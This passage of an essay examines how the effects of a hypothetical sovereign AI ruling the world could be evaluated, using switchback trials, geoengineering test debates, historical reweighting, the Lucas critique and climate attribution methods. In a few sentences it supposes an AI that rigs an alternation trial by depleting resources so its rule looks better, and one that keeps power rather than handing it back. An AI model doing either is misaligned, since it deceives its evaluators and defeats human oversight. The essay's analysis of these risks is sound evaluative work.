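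After t years there are 2ᵗ possible sequences of rulers, so the third year alone has eight potential outcomes, of which the evaluator sees one. The total effect compares the sequence in which the AI governs every year with the one in which it never governs, and a lottery will hardly ever produce either. Bojinov and Shephard therefore estimate something more modest, which is the difference that this year's ruler makes to this year's outcome, given everything that has happened so far. Their estimator divides each outcome by the probability of the choice that led to it:

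estimate for a year under the AI = (toll − forecast) / probability that the AI would govern

estimate for a year under humans = −(toll − forecast) / probability that humans would govern

The estimated effect is the average of these yearly estimates. If the lottery is a fair coin, the evaluator is equally likely each year to see the outcome under the AI or the outcome under humans, and whichever appears counts double. The doubling makes up for the outcomes that the evaluator doesn't see, so the estimator is right on average over all the ways the coin could have fallen.

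The forecast is optional, but leaving it out would make the estimate much less precise. Without it, and with a fair coin, the error in one year's estimate has a standard deviation equal to the sum of the two potential outcomes. If the toll would be 20 million deaths under humans and 19.7 million under the AI, the standard deviation is 39.7 million. If a forecast made before the coin toss is subtracted, the estimator doubles only the difference between the actual toll and the forecast, and it stays right on average even if the forecast is poor.

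A four-year trial with invented figures would look like this:

| Year | Who governs | Toll minus forecast | Estimate for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | −0.5 million | −1.0 million |
| 2 | Humans | +0.2 million | −0.4 million |
| 3 | Humans | −0.1 million | +0.2 million |
| 4 | AI | −0.3 million | −0.6 million |
| Average | | | −0.45 million |

To test whether −0.45 million could be luck, the evaluator supposes that the choice of ruler did not affect the toll in any year. The four deviations would then have been the same however the coin fell, so the evaluator can compute the estimate for all sixteen sequences of tosses. Four of the sixteen give an estimate at least as far from zero as −0.45 million, so the p-value is 0.25. This test needs no assumption about how deaths vary from year to year, because the only randomness it uses comes from the coin.

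The method requires that each option have some chance of being drawn every year, and that the evaluator know that chance. The chance may depend on the past. A cautious civilization could lower the AI's chance to one in four after a bad year, and the weights would correct for this. But if a rule always removed the AI after a bad year, the evaluator could never see how it governs after one.

### Forty-three years of alternation

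Suppose the AI's rule prevents 0.3 million deaths in each year that it governs, and that the toll varies around its forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 million. Suppose also that these variations last only a year and that nothing the AI does affects later years. If each side governs for half of n years, the margin of error at 95 per cent, in millions, is:

margin = 1.96 × 2 × 0.5 / √n = 1.96 / √n

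The margin shrinks to 0.3 million when n is (1.96 / 0.3)², or about 43 years. A trial of that length would still have only a 50 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true effect as above it. Raising the chance to 80 per cent would take about 87 years.

Large effects would show much sooner, because doubling the effect cuts the time to a quarter. An effect of 3 million deaths a year, like the one the forecast suggested earlier, would stand out in the first two years. Switching monthly instead of yearly would not shorten the trial if the monthly variations are independent. There would be twelve times as many comparisons, but each would cover a twelfth of the deaths, so the trial would still take 43 years. Faster switching helps when the disturbances are slow. A three-year recession would affect AI months and human months about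 equally, whereas yearly turns might put most of it on one side.

### What one ruler leaves to the next

Carryover is an effect that persists after the policy is switched off. To show how it affects a trial, this example keeps the immediate effect of −0.3 million but lets each year of AI rule also change the following year's toll, whoever governs then.

| Effect carried into the next year | Effect of unbroken AI rule, per year | Result of strict alternation | Result of a yearly coin toss |
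|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 million | −0.3 million | −0.3 million |
| −0.2 million | −0.5 million | −0.1 million | −0.3 million |
| +0.3 million | 0 | −0.6 million | −0.3 million |

In the middle row, the AI trains nurses who are still working the next year. Under strict alternation, every human year follows an AI year and gets credit for those nurses, so the trial finds only a fifth of the benefit. In the bottom row, the AI runs down stocks of medicine and leaves humans to replace them. This achieves nothing over time, but alternation makes the benefit look twice as large as the immediate effect. An AI that wanted to extend its authority would have a reason to govern this way.

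The coin toss gives the correct immediate effect in every row, because either ruler is equally likely to have governed the year before. The evaluator can then sort the years by who governed the year before, which gives a lagged effect of −0.2 million in the middle row, and add the two effects to get −0.5 million. Bojinov and Shephard's method covers effects at any lag. But adding the effects assumes that they don't interact, and each estimate has its own error. If the effects of AI rule last twenty years, the evaluator has to add twenty estimates, and the margin of error in a 43-year trial would be more than 1.3 million.

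Researchers running drug trials deal with carryover by waiting for one treatment to leave the body before measuring the next, a pause called a washout. Longer turns in government could serve the same purpose. If effects fade within ten years, the AI and the humans could alternate twenty-year turns, and the evaluator would use only the last ten years of each. Collecting 43 usable years would take about 86 years, but those usable years would come from only about four turns, so one bad decade could decide the result.

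Alternation hides permanent effects that begin before the years it compares. If the AI discovers a vaccine in its first year that saves a million lives annually, humans will keep using it in all their turns, so the vaccine will make no difference to the comparison between the two governments. The same holds for a species driven to extinction or a city destroyed in a war, and a catastrophe bad enough to end civilization would also end the trial. Acts with permanent effects may well be the most important things that a sovereign AI does.

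The handover may be irreversible. An AI with authority over the whole world would have to give it up on schedule, and humans would have to remain able to govern after years without practice. If the AI keeps power once it has it, the number of possible histories after t years falls from 2ᵗ to t + 1, one for each possible handover date and one in which the handover never happens. After the handover, the evaluator can observe no more years of human government and can again only compare the years before a single date with the years after it.

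### Can anyone test a change to the whole climate?

Climate researchers have argued about the same design for solar geoengineering, a policy that would also act on the whole planet at once. It would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space, most likely by adding fine particles to the stratosphere. In 2010, Alan Robock and three co-authors argued that nobody can test it without implementing it at full scale. MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, replied that a test at a fraction of full strength could give useful answers within a decade.

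Robock and his co-authors accepted that engineers could test nozzles and measure the first hours of a new cloud. But a lasting programme would spray into air that already held particles, and theory predicts that the new material would make those particles grow. Larger particles cool the Earth less effectively. Researchers could learn how much less only once a thick cloud existed, and such a cloud spreads far beyond where it began.

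Their other objection was that ordinary variation in the weather would hide the effect of a small test. RealClimate (2009), a blog on climate science, had made the point a few months earlier with two recent eruptions, Kasatochi and Sarychev, which put about 1.5 and 1 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Instruments clearly detected the clouds, but nobody could detect any effect on the climate. Pinatubo, which cooled the planet measurably, had released 20 million tonnes in 1991. Robock and his co-authors concluded that a test would need a large injection every year for about a decade, which amounts to doing geoengineering. Such a test might weaken the summer rains that more than two billion people in Africa and Asia depend on.

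Stopping geoengineering would also be dangerous, because in climate models temperatures then rise much faster than if it had never begun. The test would therefore do harm even after it ended. The industry built around the programme would lobby to continue it. The philosopher Martin Bunzl, one of the co-authors, points out in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* that doctors can try a vaccine on one person without endangering anyone else, but nobody can put a tent over part of the atmosphere.

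### The case for switching the sunlight on and off

MacMynowski and colleagues addressed the problem of noise. A weak, steady dimming of sunlight is hard to distinguish from the climate's own slow changes. If the dimming is switched on and off every few years, analysts can look for changes in temperature and rainfall that follow the same rhythm and treat everything else as noise.

To find out how long this would take, they used a computer model of the atmosphere and oceans from the UK's Met Office:

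1. They ran twelve simulations of 500 years each, in which the sun's strength rose and fell in a regular cycle. The cycles lasted from 2 to 64 years, and the largest change in sunlight was 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent.
2. They discarded the first 50 years of each run and extracted the part of the climate's response that kept time with the sun.
3. They ran the model with constant sunlight to measure natural variability, and checked the result against real climate records.
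4. They ran three further simulations with a slow, steady dimming, to represent lasting geoengineering.

The length of a test then follows from one formula:

relative error = 1 / (s × u × √N)

N is the number of years and u is the strength of the test in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. The remaining term, s, is the ratio of the climate's response to its natural noise, for a test of one watt lasting one year. As in the invented trial of the AI, halving the strength makes the test take four times as long. Putting the model's values of s into the formula gives these times for a one-watt test:

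| What the test measures | s | Years for a 50 per cent error | Years for a 25 per cent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature of the Earth | 0.83 | 6 | 23 |
| Average rainfall over land | 0.66 | 9 | 37 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 37 | 147 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 55 | 219 |

These errors are one standard deviation. A one-watt test is strong, at more than a quarter of what is needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide, yet measuring its regional effects accurately would take generations. Over most of the planet, just detecting a temperature change in a single square of the model's map, a few hundred kilometres across, would take more than fifty years, and detecting a change in rainfall would take longer.

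The claim about a single decade is that a ten-year test at 0.4 watts, roughly a tenth of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, could put a loose upper limit on the climate's sensitivity. Sensitivity here means the transient climate response, the temperature change after about seventy years of gradually increasing forcing. With 90 per cent confidence, the true value would be at most 1.5 °C above the test's estimate. If the estimate were 2 °C, for example, values above 3.5 °C would be unlikely. This margin is wide, since the accepted range at the time was 1 to 3 °C. MacMynowski and colleagues argue that the limit would still be worth having, because the worst possibilities matter most for climate policy.

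### Why a short test gets the rain wrong

The climate reacts differently to a brief dimming than to a lasting one. Oceans take much longer than land to cool, so in a short test the land cools while the sea hardly changes. In the model, the temperature response to a lasting dimming was about 3.5 times the response to a four-year cycle of the same strength. But rainfall over land responded about as strongly to the short cycle as to the slow one. Monsoon rains depend on the temperature difference between land and sea, which a short test disturbs more than a lasting programme would.

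Suppose a short test cooled the Earth by 0.1 °C and cut rainfall over land by 1 per cent. Simple scaling would suggest that 1 °C of cooling reduces rainfall by 10 per cent. But a lasting dimming of the same strength would cool the Earth by about 0.35 °C for the same 1 per cent cut, so 1 °C of cooling would reduce rainfall by only about 3 per cent. For India, a two-year cycle could exaggerate the change in rainfall relative to temperature by a factor of seven. Volcanic eruptions are misleading in the same way because they are also short.

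Analysts can correct for this by using a climate model to extrapolate from the short cycle to the long run. The test then checks the fast parts of the model, such as clouds, water vapour and snow. It can't check slow processes such as changes in ocean circulation, and MacMynowski and colleagues say no short test will be able to.

Their reply rebuts the claim that only a full-strength test could be detected above the noise, at least for global averages, but it doesn't refute much of the original argument. Even their weakest test dims the sun for everyone, and they acknowledge that "sub-scale deployment" would be an accurate name for it. They varied the sunlight in the model directly, so their results don't show how particles grow in an existing cloud, and they set aside the politics of starting and stopping. The two sides nearly agree on local harms, since a farmer in India could wait half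 a century for a rough estimate of how the test had changed the rain.

Later simulations of full deployment also found long waits. *Timescale for Detecting the Climate Response to Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (2019) used twenty simulated histories in which injections at four latitudes held warming to a chosen level. With warming held to 1.5 °C, the change in the world's average rainfall exceeded the natural noise after only 11 years, but in many individual regions, changes in temperature and rainfall were still smaller than the noise at the end of the century. The change in rainfall minus evaporation, which matters more to farmers than rainfall alone, grew as large as the noise on only 30 per cent of the land. It is somewhat reassuring that changes this hard to detect are small compared with ordinary weather, but people could neither prove nor disprove that the programme had harmed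 them.

*Technical characteristics of a solar geoengineering deployment and implications for governance* (MacMartin, Irvine and colleagues, 2019) concluded that extreme patience would be desirable in some decisions. The researchers avoid specific recommendations, but expect that any system of governance would probably need to slow down decisions that depend on knowing what the geoengineering programme caused. Otherwise people might abandon or expand it because of one bad monsoon. Linking a single drought to the programme would require simulated worlds without it, as in climate event attribution. Other decisions can be quick. If the Earth is warmer than intended, operators can add particles without knowing exactly how much cooling they have caused so far, much as a thermostat can control a house's temperature without a model of the house. People could correct a sovereign AI in the same way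 whenever an outcome drifted from its target. That would help control the outcome, but it wouldn't show whether the AI's rule was better than the alternative.

Evaluating a sovereign AI would be harder than what the climate researchers did. They could use physical models to extrapolate from short tests to long programmes, and in their model the global response was nearly proportional to the strength of the test. Nobody has a comparable model of civilization, or much reason to expect that giving the AI a tenth of the authority would produce a tenth of the effect.

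### Judging the AI by decisions that others made

An evaluator might try to avoid experiments by using past decisions by human governments. The evaluator could pick out the years in which governments did what the AI would have done, then weight those years to estimate how the AI would have performed. The weights follow the same logic as Bojinov and Shephard's. If governments chose the AI's option only a quarter of the time, each outcome that followed it counts four times.

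The trouble is that a policy consists of many decisions in a row, and the weights multiply:

weight of a history = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

Here pₖ is the probability that past rulers would make the same choice as the AI at decision k. If they chose the AI's option half the time, a run of twenty matching decisions has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. An evaluator would need about a million recorded histories to expect one that matches throughout. That history would then be weighted as if it were all of them, so any accident in it, such as an earthquake, would be counted about a million times.

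| How often past rulers chose the AI's option | Weight after twenty matching decisions |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 8 |
| 70 per cent | 1,253 |
| 50 per cent | 1,048,576 |
| 10 per cent | 10²⁰ |
| Never | Undefined |

The method can therefore work for an AI that governs almost as humans did, which is the case where its judgment matters least. A sovereign AI would be interesting because it would do things no government has done, such as allocating the whole world's medicine from one plan. Options that past rulers never chose have a probability of zero, and no weighting of the record can estimate their results because the record doesn't contain them.

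Analysts can shorten the chain by assuming that only recent decisions matter. If carryover ends after three years, so that the toll depends only on the last three decisions, the weight falls to eight, and two centuries of yearly records would contain about 25 matching runs. Bojinov and Shephard describe another common shortcut, assuming that the outcome depends only on how many times a unit received the treatment. Twenty decisions then lead to 21 possible outcomes instead of more than a million. The order no longer matters, so a government that disarms and then makes peace is assumed to do as well as one that makes peace and then disarms.

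Even the probabilities are guesses. The hedge fund knew its odds because it ran the lottery, but governments did not decide at random whether to raise taxes or declare war, and the conditions that led to the choice often affected the outcome too. For instance, governments tend to impose quarantines during epidemics, so years with quarantines have high death tolls. An evaluator who didn't account for the epidemics would conclude that quarantines cause deaths.

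### When people know that the policy has changed

Both experiments and historical records are also open to the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas set out in 1976. People act on what they expect a policy to be in future, so their response to a brief or surprising change is a poor guide to their response to a lasting one.

The target of Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, was the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. In simplified form, they had this structure:

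next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Economists estimated θ, a set of numbers describing how people behave, from past data. They then changed the policy in the equation, left θ alone and calculated the result. Lucas objected that θ comes from people's decisions about how much to spend, save and invest, which depend on the policy they expect. A new policy therefore changes θ. Better data would not help, because even a perfect estimate of the old θ would be wrong under the new policy. A model could also forecast next year's economy very well under existing policy and still be useless for comparing policies.

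Lucas's first example was household spending. He used Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed share of the income they expect in the long run. Suppose that share is 90 per cent, and that in the past a third of the variation in people's incomes was lasting and the rest temporary. Someone who receives an unexpected extra 100 dollars will regard about a third of it as lasting and spend about 30 dollars. People who know that they will receive an extra 100 dollars every year will spend 90 dollars of it, but a statistician who has observed the response to unexpected income might predict that they will spend only 30.

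In a trial that alternates between AI and human rule, everyone would know that the AI's turn would soon end. Students would not train for jobs that exist only under the AI, companies would postpone building factories, and a hostile general might wait until the next year. People would spend the human years expecting the AI to return, so those years would not show how civilization behaves when it expects to keep governing itself. Choosing the ruler by lottery would not solve this problem, because people would still expect future AI rule throughout the trial.

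*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that if a central bank keeps surprising people in the same direction, they will eventually realise that its policy has changed, and their past responses will no longer be a guide to their future ones. It also describes Leeper and Zha's 2003 argument that when the surprises are modest, the public may take a long time to notice, and the old estimates remain usable in the meantime. That argument might apply to an AI that quietly adjusted a few regulations, but it can't apply to a handover of world government, because everybody would hear about it on the first day.

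### Assembling a new policy from past surprises

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us about Policy Counterfactuals?*, offer a partial answer that works for large changes in expectations. They study policy rules, such as how far a central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up. Their evidence is policy shocks, which are departures from the existing rule. Some shocks change the interest rate at once, while others are news that it will change later.

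An invented example shows why both kinds matter. Suppose a new rule would set the interest rate one point higher this year and two points higher next year, and that everyone would know this from the start. Past data have revealed the effects of two kinds of shock:

| Shock | Effect on output this year | Effect on output next year |
|---|---|---|
| A surprise rise of one point this year | −0.3 per cent | 0 |
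| News of a one-point rise next year | −0.2 per cent | −0.3 per cent |

One unit of the surprise and two units of the news reproduce the whole path of interest rates, including what people expect at the start. Their effects add up to −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7 per cent this year and −0.6 per cent next year. An older method, proposed by Sims and Zha in 1995, uses a surprise of one point this year and another of two points next year, which gives −0.3 and −0.6 per cent. Interest rates follow the same path in both calculations, but the older one leaves out the 0.4 per cent that people cut this year because they saw next year's rise coming.

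McKay and Wolf prove that this approach gives the right answer for a broad family of economic models, and the analyst doesn't need to know which of those models is true. The proof depends on two conditions:

- People respond only to the present and expected path of the policy instrument, here the interest rate. It makes no difference to them whether a given path comes from a new rule or from departures from the old one.
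- Effects are proportional. A shock twice as large has twice the effect, a cut has the opposite effect to a rise, and the state of the economy doesn't matter.

To reproduce any possible path over T periods, the exact result also requires evidence on T different kinds of shock, and economists have measured only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore look for the mixture of known shocks that comes closest to the new rule. They used two well-known series of interest-rate shocks, one brief and one more gradual, to estimate how the economy would have responded to a fall in investment under five alternative rules. Two shocks were enough to imitate four of the rules quite accurately, but not the rule that holds the interest rate fixed.

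*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) proves a related result and describes it as a condition on where such methods apply, rather than a resolution of the Lucas critique. McKay and Wolf's method suits changes in how a government reacts to economic ups and downs, but they consider it less suited to policies that move the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target. The first condition also fails when the policymaker knows things that the public does not, because people then read information into each decision.

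A sovereign AI would break both conditions. It would probably know far more than the public, so if it closed a port, people might panic about an epidemic that nobody else had detected. People would also care who was making the decisions. They might obey a tax set by an elected parliament but revolt against the same tax set by a machine, and no past surprise from a parliament could reveal that difference. Proportional effects are also implausible, because the handover would change the long-run course of almost everything.

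The method could still answer narrower questions. If the AI set interest rates by a published rule not too different from past ones, economists could use shocks from the human era to estimate how that rule alone would affect jobs and prices. They would have to assume that households and companies respond to an interest rate the same way whoever sets it.

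## Simulating the world without the policy

A simulation uses a model of how the world works to calculate what would have happened without the policy, whereas the methods described so far rely on records of other times or places. Analysts can therefore use a simulation to study a policy that has no precedent and applies everywhere, but the result is only as reliable as the model. Climate scientists have used simulations this way for more than twenty years, because greenhouse gases spread through the whole atmosphere and there is no second Earth without them to use as a comparison.

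### Two sets of simulated weather

Climate event attribution estimates how far human emissions contributed to a particular heat wave, flood or storm. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, describe the procedure and connect it to the general theory of causation. Researchers first define the event by a threshold, such as a summer that is warmer than usual by a stated amount. They then run a climate model many times with the greenhouse gases that humans have emitted, and many times without them. Weather is chaotic, so every run turns out differently and only some runs contain the event. Let p₁ be the event's probability in the runs with emissions, and p₀ its probability in the runs without them. Then:

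attributable fraction = 1 − p₀/p₁

If the event occurs in 8 of 1,000 simulated summers with emissions and in 2 of 1,000 without them, emissions account for three quarters of the event's present probability, an attributable fraction of 0.75.

Research groups can usually do only 10 to 100 runs of each kind, and a very rare summer may not appear in any of them. They therefore fit a curve to the simulated temperatures and estimate the probability of such a summer from the curve's tail, so the estimate depends partly on the shape they assume for the curve.

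### Necessary and sufficient causes

The attributable fraction describes a change in probability, but people often want to know whether emissions caused the event, which can mean two things. Emissions were a necessary cause if the event would not have happened without them, and a sufficient cause if they were enough to bring it about. Hannart and colleagues give the example of someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and injures a person a kilometre away. The shot was necessary for the injury but hardly sufficient, because a light gust of wind could have sent the bullet elsewhere.

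They measure causation with three probabilities:

- PN, the probability of necessary causation, is the probability that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened.
- PS, the probability of sufficient causation, is the probability that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither happened.
- PNS, the probability of necessary and sufficient causation, is the probability that the event would happen with the cause and would not happen without it.

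Each of these involves both potential outcomes of the same world, so p₀ and p₁ alone don't determine them. With two further assumptions, they do:

PN = 1 − p₀/p₁

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

PNS = p₁ − p₀

One assumption is exogeneity, which means that nothing influences both whether the cause is present and whether the event occurs. It holds in a climate simulation because the researchers set the emissions themselves. The other is monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the event. For a heat wave, this requires that emissions never make an otherwise extreme summer ordinary, which is physically plausible. Where monotonicity fails, the three formulas give only lower bounds.

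A government can easily violate monotonicity. Suppose simulations show a famine in 6 of every 100 years under a sovereign AI and in 2 of every 100 without it. The formula gives a PN of 0.67. This is correct if the AI never prevents a famine, because two of the six famines would then have happened anyway. But the simulated frequencies would be the same if the AI prevented every famine that would have happened under human governments and caused six others by its own mistakes. It would then be a necessary cause of all six, and PN would be 1.

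### The European summer of 2003

The first formal study of this kind, published in 2004, examined the 2003 European heat wave. Tandon (2024), in *The evolving science of 'extreme weather attribution'*, reports an estimate of 20,000 excess deaths from the heat. The researchers chose a threshold of 1.6 °C above the average European summer temperature for 1961 to 1990 because 2003 was the first summer on record to exceed it. They concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of a summer above that threshold.

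Hannart and colleagues reworked the case. The simulations put the return period, the average wait between such summers, at 350 to 2,500 years without emissions and 100 to 1,000 years with them. For clarity they picked one value from each range, 1,250 and 125 years, so p₀ is 0.0008 and p₁ is 0.008. Then:

PN = 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9

PS = 1 − 0.992/0.9992 = 0.0072

On these figures, emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heat wave and almost certainly not a sufficient one. The probability of necessity of 0.9 depends on which return periods we pick. It falls to 0.71 with the shortest in each range and to 0.6 with the longest.

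The answer also depends on how we define the event. Instead of a heat wave in 2003, Hannart and colleagues considered at least one such heat wave in 200 years, roughly the industrial period. If the yearly probability p stays constant, the probability of at least one in τ years is 1 − (1 − p)^τ.

| Event | p₀ | p₁ | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat wave in 2003 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 0.0072 |
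| At least one in 200 years | 0.15 | 0.80 | About 0.8 | About 0.8 |

With the longer period, emissions are likely to be both a necessary and a sufficient cause. The calculation treats the whole industrial period as if it had been as warm as 2003, which Hannart and colleagues call unrealistic. Allowing for gradual warming would lower the probability of sufficient causation (PS), perhaps considerably, and the probability of necessary causation (PN) slightly.

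### Blame and choice

Blame depends on the probability of necessity (PN). A court asks whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's action, and a civil claim succeeds if the answer is probably no. This requires a PN above one half, which means the cause more than doubled the event's probability. García-Portela and Maraun, in *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change?*, note that courts have used this threshold in asbestos cases.

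Hannart and colleagues argue that the probability of sufficiency (PS) usually matters more when someone chooses a policy, because a high PS means that the policy will reliably achieve its aim. For example, a ban on gun sales would be sufficient to reduce accidental shootings, even if strict regulation could do the same. Climate planners need PS to assess the harm that continued emissions will do, but they also need the probability of necessity (PN) to assess the harm that cutting emissions will prevent.

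In the famine example, PN is at least 0.67, so when a famine happens, the AI's rule is probably to blame. But if monotonicity holds, PS is only 0.04, which means AI rule would cause a famine in about 4 per cent of the years that would have had none under human governments. A finding of blame after one famine doesn't settle whether to keep the AI, because whoever decides would have to weigh those four extra famines a century against whatever else its rule achieves.

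The attributable fraction describes an event's probability, so it also can't be read as a share of the damage. One study estimated that Hurricane Harvey did about 90 billion dollars of damage and that the attributable fraction for its rainfall was about three quarters, so it attributed 67 billion dollars to climate change. Tandon cites the criticism that this method wrongly assumes weather just below the threshold does no harm. Some of the researchers behind the Harvey estimate later warned against using the fraction this way. A later study of the 2003 heat wave instead estimated how deaths rise with each degree of heat in a given city. The PN for the European event may have been as high as 0.9, but the study attributed only 64 of 315 deaths in London, about a fifth, to climate change, because some people would have died in the milder summer too.

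### What if the models get the weather wrong?

All these figures come from climate models, whose reliability varies with the type of event. According to the US National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), confidence is highest for extreme heat and cold, and high for large-scale heavy rain. It is lowest for thunderstorms and tornadoes, which depend on processes too small for most global models to simulate. Many poorer regions also lack long weather records.

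Much of the difficulty comes from atmospheric circulation, the pattern of winds and pressure systems that brings a storm to one place on one day. Climate models project fairly consistently that warming makes air hotter and moister, but their projections of circulation often differ. The storyline approach avoids this problem by taking the circulation as given. Researchers simulate the same storm over today's warm sea and over a cooler pre-industrial one, then compare the rainfall. This shows how warming changed the storm's severity, but not how probable the storm was.

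Lloyd and Shepherd (2023), in *Foundations of attribution in climate-change science*, defend this approach with old figures on deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian cavalry. Over twenty years the deaths followed the pattern statisticians expect of rare chance events, so it was reasonable to treat them as chance for the army as a whole. But each death involved a particular horse and man, and the commanding officer could probably have named something that would have prevented it. Lloyd and Shepherd regard both descriptions as valid answers to different questions.

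Some climate scientists object that storylines could overstate human influence, because researchers who look only at heat and moisture will always find some human influence. García-Portela and Maraun reply that holding the circulation fixed can understate the effect as well as exaggerate it. They add that the probabilistic approach is often open to the same objection, since it depends on models that simulate circulation poorly.

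A storyline could mislead someone evaluating the AI. Suppose, for example, the AI distributes food better than human governments would, but its farming policy dries out the land and doubles the chance of a severe drought.

| | Under the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a severe drought in a given year | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Deaths if a drought occurs | 2 million | 3 million |
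| Expected deaths per year | 200,000 | 150,000 |

An evaluator who used a storyline that took the drought as given would credit the AI with saving a million lives. One who also simulated how often droughts occur would find that the AI's rule causes 50,000 more deaths a year on average. If the models can't simulate drought reliably, only the storyline is credible, and the evaluator must say that it leaves out any effect the AI had on the drought itself.

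### Would this storm have existed at all?

Pielke, in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, rejects the attribution of individual events. Small disturbances grow until the weather differs everywhere, so a world without human influence would have had different weather every day. He cites an estimate that an observer would need about 10³⁰ years of records to find two matching weather patterns over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. A study of Hurricane Dorian, which struck North Carolina in 2019, found that climate change had raised the likelihood of its extreme rainfall by 8 to 18 per cent. Pielke replies that without human influence there would have been no Dorian. He compares the question to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married someone else, in which case her child would have been a different person.

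Pielke is right that the alternative world would not have contained Dorian. But a heat wave defined by a threshold is identified by its size, so its counterpart in the alternative world doesn't need the same winds on the same afternoon. Pielke accepts that scientists can detect and explain changes in weather statistics. He disagrees with Hannart and colleagues about whether those statistics can support a claim about one event. They argue that emissions can be a necessary cause of a heat wave above the threshold in 2003, and that refusing to say so is often too cautious. The Dorian study should be read more modestly, as an estimate of how much more rain a storm like that drops over a warmer sea.

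Within a few decades of the handover to the AI, most newborn children would not have existed in the counterfactual world, because their parents would have met other partners or conceived at other times. Evaluators therefore can't ask whether one of those children would have died without the AI, but they can still compare how many children die in the two worlds.

### Attribution without a climate model

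Some researchers avoid climate models by working from observations alone. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024), in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution*, describe a regression of this form:

average weather in year t = m₀ + human influences in year t + natural influences in year t

Here m₀ is the pre-industrial climate. The analyst estimates from the record how strongly each influence affects the weather, then sets the human influences to zero to get a statistical counterfactual. This method relies on Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series Granger-causes a second if its past values improve predictions of the second that already use the second's own past and the remaining variables.

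This approach is quick and needs little computing power, and errors in a climate model don't affect it. But a variable missing from the regression can produce a false result. To find out whether El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, makes rainstorms heavier, we have to account for global warming, which influences both. Risser and colleagues therefore recommend combining observations with simulations.

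Such a regression would work poorly for a sovereign AI. It can separate human from natural influences on the climate because human influence has grown gradually and unevenly, while natural influences rose and fell. The AI's authority would begin all at once, so neither a regression nor a forecast could separate its effect from that of a vaccine introduced in the same year.

### A world without the Montreal Protocol

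The Montreal Protocol is perhaps the best example of a worldwide policy that scientists have judged against a simulated alternative. In this 1987 treaty, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Molina and Rowland had proposed in 1974 that CFCs destroy ozone, the gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Every country eventually joined the treaty, and CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so no region can serve as a control.

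Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a future in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 per cent a year. In their model, chemistry, radiation and the movement of air could each affect the others. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Severe polar losses, which in reality are seasonal, lasted all year. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning radiation had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes.

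In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics hardly changed until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years. Stronger upward movement of air had cooled the region until reactions like those in the Antarctic ozone hole could begin there. Extending the earlier trend would have missed this collapse.

Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, added the effect of ultraviolet radiation, which damages plants so that they grow less and take up less carbon dioxide. In the simulated world without the treaty, plants and soils held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by 2080–2099. This raised carbon dioxide in the air by 115 to 235 parts per million and caused perhaps 0.5 to 1 °C of warming. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. According to CEEDS's *The beneficial climate impact of the Montreal Protocol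 through protecting plants*, the world without the treaty would have been 2.5 °C warmer by 2100, including 1.7 °C from the chemicals' own greenhouse effect.

Evidence for the different parts of these calculations varies greatly:

| Part of the calculation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| CFCs destroy ozone | Laboratory measurements, observations of the atmosphere and models |
| Ozone over the tropics collapses in the 2050s | Reactions observed over Antarctica, applied to conditions never observed in the tropics |
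| Ultraviolet radiation reduces plant growth | Published experiments, extended to much higher levels of radiation |
| Production grows by 3 per cent a year | An assumption about what people would have done |

Researchers can test the chemistry by simulating the real world, where the treaty exists, and comparing the result with measured ozone. They can't test the assumed growth rate this way, because there is no world without the treaty to measure. If production grows at 3 per cent a year, it doubles every 23 years and is about twelve times as large in 2065 as in 1980. At 1 per cent, it would only slightly more than double over the same period.

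The assumption also covers how people react to damage. The Wire Science points out that in the scenario used by Young and colleagues, people don't know that CFCs harm ozone, even when the effects become clear in the 2040s. Real governments would probably have noticed and acted. Young himself hoped that the world would never have reached the simulated catastrophe, according to a Lancaster University press release adapted in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*.

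The simulation is still strong evidence that the treaty was beneficial, because continued CFC production would have destroyed more ozone at any plausible growth rate. The size of the benefit is much less certain. If governments would otherwise have banned CFCs twenty years later, the treaty's effect is the damage prevented by acting earlier, which may be far smaller than the damage prevented relative to a world that never reacted. An evaluator of a sovereign AI would also have to assume how human governments would have acted without it. Almost any AI would look good compared with a simulation in which those governments ignore every worsening problem for fifty years.

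### Can we simulate societies as well?

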